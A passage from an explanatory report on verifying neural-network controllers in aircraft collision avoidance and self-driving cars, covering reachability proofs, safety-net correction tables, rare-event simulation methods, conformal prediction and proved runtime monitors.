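1. They divided the possible states into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
2. They started with all the cells where an encounter can begin.
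3. For each of these cells and each possible advisory, they calculated which cells the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. They repeated the third step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

If no reachable cell contains a near-collision, the system is safe for as long as the encounter lasts. The method is sound but incomplete because it assumes that every advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible throughout it, so the cells it counts as reachable can include near-collisions that could never happen.

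VCAS needed 653,600 cells and 5.5 hours of processor time to find the possible advisories. HCAS needed 74 million cells and 227 hours. The researchers proved both systems safe under their basic assumptions. For VCAS, the intruder flies level and the pilot responds immediately. For HCAS, both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second, and the intruder flies straight. The researchers then made the assumptions more realistic:

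| Change | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s² | VCAS | Proved safe |
| The difference is up to 6 ft/s² | VCAS | Not proved |
| The pilot responds up to three seconds late | VCAS | Proved only with an added rule against repeated reversals |
| Turn rates differ from the expected values by up to 0.2 degrees per second | HCAS | Proved only after retraining, which made the system alert more often |
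| Position measurements are wrong by up to 5% | HCAS | Not proved |
| Both aircraft fly at the same speed | HCAS | Not proved |

A pilot who responds late may still be following an old instruction to climb when the network issues one to descend. The aircraft then passes above the intruder, the network switches to advising a climb, and the cycle repeats. With position errors, the analysis could not rule out endless switching between strong left and strong right turns, a weakness that the single-decision properties also allow.

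The VCAS proof is consistent with the unsafe advice that others found in VCAS networks. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states that can arise when a pilot has followed the network's advice from the start, with accelerations in a narrow range. A network can still give bad advice in other states, and a pilot in real traffic might enter one of them by ignoring an advisory.

### Collisions in the early prototype

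*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the 45 networks that Katz's team had studied, over almost their full range of speeds. It assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least avoid collisions under these conditions.

They worked backwards from the near-collisions, dividing all such states into 1,267,200 groups and calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks to see which of these earlier states would have produced the required turn, discarded the rest, and went back another second. If this led back to a state where the aircraft were out of range of each other, more than 60,760 feet apart, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

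Researchers made the number of states finite by analysing a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network. They could then run the network at each grid point, whatever its size or design, instead of reasoning about its layers. When they found a near-collision in the rounded system, they replayed it on the original networks.

The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replays too. In one case, the intruder approaches from behind and the other aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the network's advice turns the aircraft back into it. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction, but they are at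 opposite ends of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved that the rounded version avoids near-collisions when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision with the original networks. For the two fixed speeds used in the HCAS study, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. The earlier proof for HCAS therefore depended heavily on its choice of speeds.

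These safety proofs apply only to the rounded system and check for near-collisions only once a second. Aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. These limits don't affect the collisions they found, because anyone can reproduce them by running the original networks.

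Random simulation would have missed most of these cases. An earlier assessment of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for each of two kinds of encounter. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In all 150 million encounters that started at different altitudes, the fastest aircraft to have a near-collision was flying at 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found.

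### Safety nets

A safety net combines a network with a small table of corrections. Engineers compare the network with the original table in advance and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

Damour and colleagues introduced the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, they fixed both aircraft's speeds, considered only aircraft at the same altitude, and divided the remaining input range into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they used verifiers to try to prove that the network gives only advice consistent with the table. If the proof failed, they added the table's entry for that box to the safety net. The proofs cover every value in a box, including those between the table's points, but Damour's team did not publish the details needed to reproduce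 the work.

In June 2026, Christensen's team at the German Aerospace Center published a complete implementation for HCAS and VCAS. They used enumeration rather than proof, running each network on every point of its grid. HCAS has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, and VCAS has nine with 4,053,465 each, for a total of 38.6 million points.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
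| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points that need a correction | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's answer at every grid point. Both versions would fit in 512 megabytes and answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor. ACAS X needs only one answer per second. The network's accuracy affects only how many corrections the system has to store, so even a poor network would give correct answers with enough corrections.

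### Would this satisfy a regulator?

Christensen and colleagues list 11 objectives from draft guidance on machine learning by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and argue that safety nets meet them fully or in part. One objective is to establish a limit on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs than in training. Statistical theory gives only very loose limits for large networks, but here the enumeration has already checked every permitted grid point, so the limit is zero. Other objectives are to verify the network against its requirements, and the enumeration does this for the requirement that the system match the table.

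This argument is sound for that requirement, but it doesn't show that the aircraft is safe, because the system in flight also encounters states that are not on the grid. It rounds each one to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate. In HCAS, neighbouring directions on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 20,000 feet away can be about 1,600 feet to one side of where the system places it. Christensen's team leaves guarantees between the grid points to future work. Bak and Tran's method suits systems that round their inputs, so it could test whether this rounding is safe.

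The enumeration also relies on the table being correct. Jeannin's team found billions of points in an ACAS X table where they could prove that a different advisory was safer, and a network that copied the table perfectly would have given the less safe advisory at every one of them. The HCAS table that Christensen's team used sets both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HCAS safe in some cases, including when the two speeds are equal, although the approximations in their method may be the reason.

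Christensen's team argues that checking every grid point also covers the objectives, among the 11, that concern stability and robustness. But if stability means that a small change in the inputs should not reverse the advice, matching the table is not enough. The table itself may switch from left to right between neighbouring points, so a small sensor error could reverse the advice even though both answers match the table. The mapping to the objectives is also the researchers' own, and EASA was consulting on a new version of the guidance in 2026.

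### What does the network add?

A safety net can be built only when the correct answer at every grid point is already known. The network therefore just compresses those answers, and it is useful only if the result takes less space than other ways of storing them.

For HCAS and VCAS, a lookup table that gives only the best advisory would be smaller than the safety nets. It could store one byte for each grid point in a fixed order, so that each advisory's position identifies its state. This would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, compared with 4.76 and 222.83 MiB for the safety nets, and would avoid the 346 hours of training. Christensen's team compares its systems with a 4-gigabyte table for ACAS X, but that table describes a much larger system and stores a score for every advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that ACAS X uses those scores to choose between advisories when there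 are several intruders, and the new safety nets do not keep them.

Christensen's team estimates that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. The plain list would also shrink, to about 17 MiB, if each advisory were stored in half a byte, which is enough to distinguish nine advisories.

Compression matters more for the full systems. Christensen's team estimates that ACAS Xa would have about 130 million states for each network and ACAS Xu about 1.2 billion, some 22,000 times as many as HCAS. With 40 networks, ACAS Xu would have 48 billion states. Enumeration would still be practical, since a computer checking a million states a second would finish in about 13 hours. The obstacle would be memory, because the plain list would take 48 gigabytes. If the networks were right as often as those for HCAS, the safety net would need about 170 million corrections, which would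 take more than 2 gigabytes at 13 bytes each in the compact format. To fit in 512 megabytes, the networks could be wrong on no more than about one state in 1,200, while learning a more complicated table than the one for HCAS.

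## What can simulation show where enumeration and proof stop?

Simulation can test a complete system, including its sensors, its pilots and the traffic around it, in situations too complicated to enumerate or to cover with a proof. If engineers know how often each situation arises, they can also use simulation to estimate how often the system will fail. Plain random runs take too long when failures are rare. Faster methods exist, but some can badly underestimate the risk without any warning. All these methods depend on the accuracy of the simulator and of the assumed frequency of each situation.

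### What a simulation campaign estimates

Engineers call the things that vary from run to run "disturbances". They include wind, sensor errors and the actions of other people. Each run draws a set of disturbances x from a probability distribution p, and the failure probability is the total probability of every x that makes the system fail:

P(failure) = Σ p(x), summed over every x for which the system fails

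The answer therefore depends on both the system and the distribution. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives near-collision rates for TCAS, the older collision avoidance system for airliners, and its successor ACAS Xa on three sets of simulated encounters.

| Set of encounters | Number | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
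| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

ACAS Xa did better on every set, but its rate was more than 100 times higher on the third set than on the first. To convert these rates to rates per flight hour, an engineer would need to know how often aircraft get into such encounters.

### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method, known as Monte Carlo sampling, draws each run from p and counts the failures. In N runs, a system with failure probability p fails about Np times, give or take √(Np). Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give the number of runs needed for a relative error of ε:

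N ≈ (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 10% takes 10⁸ runs, which produce about 100 failures, with a standard deviation of 10. Getting within 10% at 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many runs. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, the same 10% standard error takes 10¹¹ runs.

If each run simulates ten seconds of driving in real time, 10⁸ runs take 32 years on one computer or 12 days on a thousand. If the goal is only to show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁶, 4.6 million runs without a failure are enough.

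### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous disturbances more common and then corrects for having done so. The engineer draws runs from a new distribution q and gives each failure a weight:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Suppose a car brakes in time unless its detector misses a pedestrian in three successive camera frames, and it misses each frame independently with probability 0.01. The failure probability is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. If the engineer raises the chance of a miss to 0.5 in the simulation, one run in eight fails on average. To correct for the change, the engineer counts each failure as (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶ of a failure, so the average over all runs is still expected to be 10⁻⁶. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% then takes about 700 runs instead of 100 million.

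In a real system nobody knows in advance which disturbances cause failures, so the computer has to learn q. The cross-entropy method starts with a distribution close to p, runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, adjusts q to make similar runs more common, and repeats. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compares a version of this method with a method the paper introduces, in which a neural network chooses each disturbance based on the system's current state. Each estimate used 50,000 samples.

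| Simulated failure | Probability | Average error, plain sampling | Average error, cross-entropy | Average error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced pendulum tips too far | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| A car hits a pedestrian at a crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Two aircraft collide | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| An F-16 fighter hits the ground | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

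The probabilities in the second column are themselves estimates from ten million plain samples. For the pendulum, about 200 of those samples were failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7%.

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. It therefore missed one of the two kinds of failure, and its estimates were about 54% too low on average. The estimates varied by only about 5 percentage points over ten trials, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns of such undetected underestimates and proposes a sampling method with a mathematical check on its efficiency.

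A badly chosen q can give a far worse estimate. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) simulated a self-driving car changing lanes on a motorway. The car broke a safe-distance rule in 0.91% of runs. An importance sampler that made the car overlook half of all obstacles estimated this rate as 0.0000014%.

This can happen because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per disturbance, and a long run has many disturbances. If the detector really misses 1% of frames and the engineer raises this rate to 50% for 100 frames, a typical run has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost all of the true probability belongs to runs with few misses, which the sampler almost never draws.

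### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. For a car, the steps might be coming within ten metres of another vehicle, then within five, within two, and finally hitting it. If one run in ten reaches each step from the one before, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁴ = 10⁻⁴, and the engineer only has to estimate probabilities of about a tenth.

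Innes and Ramamoorthy let the computer choose the steps. They wrote each traffic rule in a temporal logic that gives every run a safety margin, which is negative if the car breaks the rule. The method then works as follows:

1. Run 250 simulations and record the smallest margin in each.
2. Discard the 25 safest, and set the threshold at the margin that separates them from the rest.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor crossed the threshold. Simulate the rest of the run again with new random disturbances.
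4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.
5. Multiply together the fractions that survived each round and the fraction of the final runs that break the rule.

If 90% of simulations survive each round, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 131 rounds. In the ideal case, starting with 1,500 simulations instead of 250 gives an error of about 10% after some 21,000 runs, many of them partial, while plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same error.

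| Rule | Share of runs that break it | 250 plain runs | Learned importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.0007% | 0.88% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0 | less than 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.15% |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.47% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.0048% | 0 | 0 | 0.035% |

Splitting gave the best estimates, but for the last rule its average over five attempts was about seven times too high. The reference value for that rule rests on only about five violations in 100,000 plain runs, so it is imprecise, but not imprecise enough to explain the difference. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that the result depended on how many runs they discarded in each round. With a poor choice, all the surviving runs ended up with the same margin, and the method could not continue.

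Norden and colleagues used splitting on a commercial product, Comma AI's driver-assistance system OpenPilot. They connected its software to a driving simulator with five other vehicles, varied the weather and the other drivers' behaviour, and counted a failure when a collision was less than a tenth of a second away. Failures occurred in about one in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once every 1,250 miles. For failures this rare, splitting cut the estimate's variance by up to ten times compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling was better for events more common than about one in a thousand.

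Many of the failures happened in heavy rain or when the sun shone into the camera. In one, the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of that warning and accelerated into the car. Neither part had failed badly on its own, so separate tests or proofs for each part could have missed the problem.

### Searching for failures in ACAS X

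*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, called falsification; finding the most likely failure; and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification usually works by minimising the safety margin. An optimiser changes the disturbances, keeps changes that bring the system closer to failure, and stops when the margin falls below zero. However, adverse enough disturbances can make almost any system fail, so the search may find failures that teach designers little, such as another driver swerving into the car at the last moment.

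Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing the system, and reported their findings to its developers. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model based on radar records supplied the starting positions. The simulated pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. When a pilot had no advisory to follow, the search controlled how the aircraft climbed, descended and turned.

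The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which lead to the highest total reward:

- At each one-second step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely manoeuvres cost more.
- If the run ends in a near-collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

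Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a near-collision, the one with the highest reward is the most probable. The penalty for distance guides the search before it finds a failure.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. Lee's team therefore had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead of the manoeuvres. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying them. It built a tree of seed sequences and ran most simulations on the branches that had scored best, and some on branches it had rarely tried.

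With 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Plain sampling found none in the same computing time. In one case, the system told one pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before that pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft.

The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, which started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre. In some of these, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two about who should climb, and all three were told to follow the same climb rate. They got closer horizontally without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

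Lee's team then ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search when only one failed. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 paths to a near-collision that occurred only with ACAS X. With the roles reversed, it found 39 that occurred only with TCAS. These results agree with the random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall, and gave the developers specific cases where the new system was worse. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

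The 18% is not a failure probability, because the search deliberately steered the aircraft towards each other. Nor does it show that the other 82 encounters were safe, since the search may have missed a failure. The methods in this section therefore answer different questions:

| Method | Result | Typical way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | A failure probability | Too few runs contain a failure |
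| Importance sampling | A failure probability, with examples | It misses one kind of failure and gives too low an estimate |
| Splitting | A failure probability, with examples | The surviving runs become too alike |
| Falsification | An example of a failure | The example may be extremely unlikely |
| Adaptive stress testing | A likely example of a failure | It may miss a likelier one |

Some tools both find failures and estimate their probability. For example, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the simulation runs so far and uses it to choose the next ones.

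### Miles on the road

Developers of self-driving cars turned to simulation partly because road testing alone would take too long. Kalra and Paddock made the best-known version of this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free testing, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

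In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects, as with flight-control software, that the calculation ignores what engineers already know about the car. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to support even with that knowledge.

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published a way to learn more from each test mile. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous moves around the car under test, but only at moments when such a move could cause a crash. The rest of the time, traffic behaved as it does in recorded driving. Because few moments differ from normal traffic, each run's weight is a product of only a few ratios, which avoids the vanishing weights that ruin importance sampling over long runs. Feng's team drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added the simulated traffic to what the car perceived.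 They reported that this measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

Driverless fleets have since covered distances that were impractical in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It also reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Serious injuries are common enough for this comparison, but deaths are too rare, because at the average rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal accidents over that distance. The software also changed during those miles, so part of the record covers older versions.

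Waymo still relies heavily on simulation. In February 2026, it reported nearly 200 million driverless miles on the road and billions in simulation. It also described a new simulator, based on an AI model from Google DeepMind, that generates camera and laser-scanner data for events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado. This lets Waymo test rare events, but the shortage of real examples makes it hard to check whether the generated data are realistic.

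### Guarantees from samples

Sampling can also support formal guarantees about a single learned component. For example, conformal prediction puts an error margin around a network's outputs without using any information about how the network works.

For example, an engineer might test the network that estimates a reactor's temperature on 999 new thermal-camera images with known temperatures, and find that its largest error is 4 degrees. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors. The chance that it is the largest is therefore one in 1,000, so the true temperature will be within 4 degrees of the estimate with a probability of at least 99.9%. For a lower probability, such as 90%, the engineer would use the 900th-smallest error instead of the largest.

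This probability is an average over all sets of 999 images that the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set could contain no difficult images. The chance that more than one future image in 1,000 will exceed the margin is up to 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the engineer needs about 4,600 images.

Even then, the guarantee is much weaker than a proof for every image:

- If the network reads one image per second, an error rate of one in 1,000 allows about 86 bad readings a day.
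- The errors may all fall on one kind of image. If steam covers the lens in one image out of 1,000, the network could be wrong every time that happens.
- The images must come from the same source as those in service. Pictures from normal operation say little about how the network will read an overheating reactor, which is when the trip matters.
- It gives no protection against someone who chooses the inputs. If a network is right on 99.9% of the 10³⁷⁴ images close to a photograph, it is still wrong on 10³⁷¹ of them.

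Other methods use stronger assumptions to try to estimate smaller probabilities. Levy and Perl recommend RoMA, a tool that makes small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. It checks whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, rescales them if they do not, and uses the normal curve to calculate how often they would exceed a chosen limit. On the early ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took less than 16 minutes and its results were within 1% of the exact ones.

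Extrapolating from a fitted normal curve to rare cases is dangerous. Suppose the values average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the limit is 0.5. The limit is six standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a probability of about one in a billion of exceeding it, even if the engineer has tried only 1,000 changes. Those 1,000 samples can show that the curve fits typical values, but they contain almost no information about one-in-a-billion cases. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption does not hold for every kind of network and input.

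*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless argues that statistical guarantees are the realistic goal for large networks, because proofs do not scale to them. Engineers also cannot argue that a network may have no dangerous faults at all, as they might for well-developed software, because failures of learned components are too easy to find. The paper's definition of reliability weights each wrong answer by how often the input that produces it occurs in service, so it too requires engineers to know what the system will encounter.

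### Is the simulator right?

Engineers usually check a simulator by repeating real events in it. They can drive the same manoeuvre on a test track and in simulation and compare braking distances, or feed recorded traffic into the simulator and compare the detector's output with its output on the road. The comparison is more convincing if the engineers did not use the same events to tune the simulator.

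Sensors are particularly hard to imitate. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a statistical model on 65,500 real detections to predict when the detector would miss an object or misplace it. They then added those errors to the simulated scene instead of generating artificial laser scans. They acknowledge that this model may be inaccurate, and that their simulated traffic did not react to the car as real drivers would.

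Errors that look small can change the result greatly. The probability of 10⁻⁶ in the missed-pedestrian example is correct only if the detector misses each frame independently. Suppose the sun shines into the camera in one scene out of 1,000, and the detector then misses 90% of frames. The overall share of missed frames rises only from 1% to 1.09%, which could easily go unnoticed in a comparison with road data. But the chance of three misses in a row becomes about 730 times higher, at roughly 0.001 × 0.9³ = 0.00073.

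Simplifications can also make a system look worse than it is. Lee's simulator left out the early traffic alerts that ACAS X gives pilots, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were probably more common in simulation than in real flight. On the other hand, the simulator assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed.

Engineers can test how much an estimate depends on the distribution. With importance sampling, they can do this without new runs by changing p in the weights. If the detector misses 2% of frames instead of 1%, the same failed runs give a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁶, eight times higher. This works only for changes that the engineers think of. Norden and colleagues also point out that no sampling method can correct for unrealistic images or unrealistic models of human behaviour.

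Any simulation is also limited by how closely its probabilities match the real ones. If the real probability of every event is within d of its probability in the simulator, the estimated failure probability is wrong by at most d. To support a claim of 10⁻⁶ in this way, engineers would have to know the real mix of situations to within about one part in a million, which takes millions of observations. They would therefore still need some of the real-world observation that simulation was meant to avoid. But they can reuse records of traffic and weather to test every new version of the software, whereas a road test counts fully only for the version on the road.

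Proofs and simulations both depend on models, but a proof usually requires fewer assumptions. The proof for the simplified system VCAS covers every pilot whose acceleration is within 5 ft/s² of the expected value, however often each value occurs. A simulation must model those frequencies correctly as well as the range, but it can include details that would make a proof impractical. Lee's team ran the actual ACAS X software and found several near-collisions that happened because an aircraft turned. The 2015 proof about ACAS X had assumed that aircraft never turn.

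## How are proof, enumeration and simulation combined in one system?

Engineers divide a system so that each method handles the part it suits. They prove a property of a small component or a simplified model, enumerate all inputs to code that has few possible inputs, and use simulation and field data to test the assumptions behind the proof. Some designs put a simple proved monitor around an unproved network, while others adapt the network or the problem to make a proof possible. Aviation authorities have begun with learned components whose failure would do limited harm. The main international standard for learned components was still a draft in December 2026.

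### A proved monitor around an unproved network

A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks a complex one during operation and overrides it when a safety condition is about to fail. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design for control systems with the Simplex architecture, in which the monitor switches between a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe and a simple backup controller. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes a similar design.

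The proof uses an invariant, as the proof about the train doors does. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) requires a set of states from which the backup controller can always keep the system inside the set. If the system starts in this set, and the monitor lets the network act only when the next state will also be in it, the system never leaves the set, whatever the network does.

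Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle d metres away at a speed of v metres per second, and its brakes slow it by at least 6 m/s². It needs up to v²/12 metres to stop, so the invariant is

d ≥ v²/12

Braking preserves this condition. At exactly 6 m/s², both sides shrink by the same amount, and harder braking makes the right side shrink faster. The monitor runs ten times a second, and the network might accelerate at up to 3 m/s² between checks. Before it lets the network act, the monitor therefore checks that the invariant would still hold a tenth of a second later in the worst case:

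d − (0.1v + 0.015) ≥ (v + 0.3)²/12

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the monitor brakes if the obstacle is less than 36.4 metres away. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds longer to respond, the threshold rises by about 6 metres.

Enumeration can check the monitor's program. If the program reads speed as a 9-bit number and distance as an 11-bit number, both in steps of 0.1, there are 1,048,576 possible pairs, and a computer can compare the program's answer with the formula's for every pair in less than a second. If the program also rounds speeds up and distances down, the result covers the values between the steps.

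Simulation measures how often the monitor brakes unnecessarily. The safety proof does not cover this, since even a monitor that never let the car move would satisfy it.

The braking figure has to come from track tests. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s², a car that starts braking from 20 m/s at 36.4 metres will hit the obstacle at about 13.5 m/s (49 km/h). The engineer can keep the car off wet roads or nearly double the threshold to 70.7 metres by assuming the lower figure everywhere.

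### When the monitor shares the network's faults

The monitor also needs the distance d to the obstacle. If it gets d from the same network that steers the car, and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will not brake. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the case where d is correct.

Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues extend, gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, which uses a laser scanner and ordinary geometry instead of learning. A proof shows that it finds every obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the detector's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 10 centimetres. The detector is then certain to find anything at least 46 centimetres tall at 36.4 metres, but a 30-centimetre object only within 20 metres. A car that must stop for 30-centimetre objects has to stay below about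 14.6 m/s (53 km/h). The scanner took two readings a second in Bansal and colleagues' driving simulations, and that half-second gap between checks raises the braking threshold at 20 m/s from 36.4 to 48.9 metres.

Two separate detectors can still fail together if they share an earlier step. For example, a filter that removes noise from the laser data might delete a low obstacle before either detector runs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee no longer holds if the monitor uses any learned output that the network's obstacle detector depends on. Let f₁ be the probability that a missed obstacle misleads the car's planner, and f₃ the probability that the shared fault also disables the monitor. When both the shared step and the network's detector are faulty, the car fails with probability f₁f₃. A fully separate monitor would have reduced this probability to zero.

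Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use one learned output, the position of the lanes, so that it doesn't make an emergency stop for an obstacle in the next lane. The network's obstacle detector does not depend on the lane detector, so the guarantee still holds when obstacle detection alone fails. But low sun or heavy rain could make both fail at once. Suppose a lane fault misleads the planner with probability 0.2, and the other faults spread with probability 0.9. By the paper's formulas, the car then fails with probability 0.92 without a monitor, 0.2 with the original monitor and 0.85 with the monitor that uses lane positions. In this example, using lane positions removes most of the monitor's benefit, although Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal.

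The new design also reduces emergency stops in a safer way. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the planner the limit that the action would break, and the planner can propose another action. The monitor checks that action too and brakes if it is unsafe, so the guarantee still holds.

The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road. Aircraft cannot fall back on stopping, so their designers need an invariant that holds in flight, such as the safe regions for ACAS X.

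### Proofs that assume a limit on perception error

Sometimes no simple detector can replace the network, as with the thermal camera in the reactor example. Engineers can then assume a limit on the network's error, prove the rest of the system safe under that assumption, and use data to test the limit:

1. In the model of the system, replace the camera and its network with the true value plus any error up to e.
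2. Calculate every state that the closed loop (the controller together with the system it steers) can reach with such errors, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for aircraft encounters.
3. Compare the real network's estimates with known true values, in recordings or simulation, and use conformal prediction to choose an e that holds with a stated probability.
4. If no reachable state is unsafe, the system is safe with at least that probability.

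The probability has to apply to a whole run. If e holds for 99.9% of single readings, the probability that at least one error in a run of 100 readings exceeds e could be up to 10%. The engineer can instead record the largest error in each of 999 runs and use the largest of these as e, treating each run like one of the 999 thermal-camera images.

Using a single error limit for every situation can make the proof fail. For example, a network that estimates distance might be wrong by up to 4 metres for obstacles 60 metres away, but by at most 0.3 metres within 20 metres. A proof that assumes an error of up to 4 metres at every distance cannot show that a car will stop 2 metres short of a wall, even if it always does. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore sets different limits for different states. In its case study,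 a standard test problem where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the calculated sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with limits that vary only with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) decides where to divide the states with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate solutions.

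More regions require more data. If a run may pass through ten regions and the total chance of exceeding any limit must stay below 0.1%, each region's limit must hold with 99.99% probability. By the same method, that takes 9,999 recorded runs through each region instead of 999.

The limit also applies only in conditions like those in the recordings. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing these conditions into a contract for each learned component. The contract lists the component's assumptions, such as those about sensor quality and weather, and the requirements its outputs should meet when those assumptions hold. If they do not hold, the component should report "unknown" instead of a confident answer. A runtime monitor can then act on some of the proof's assumptions, for example by slowing the car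 when a sensor detects rain.

### A generated image in place of the camera

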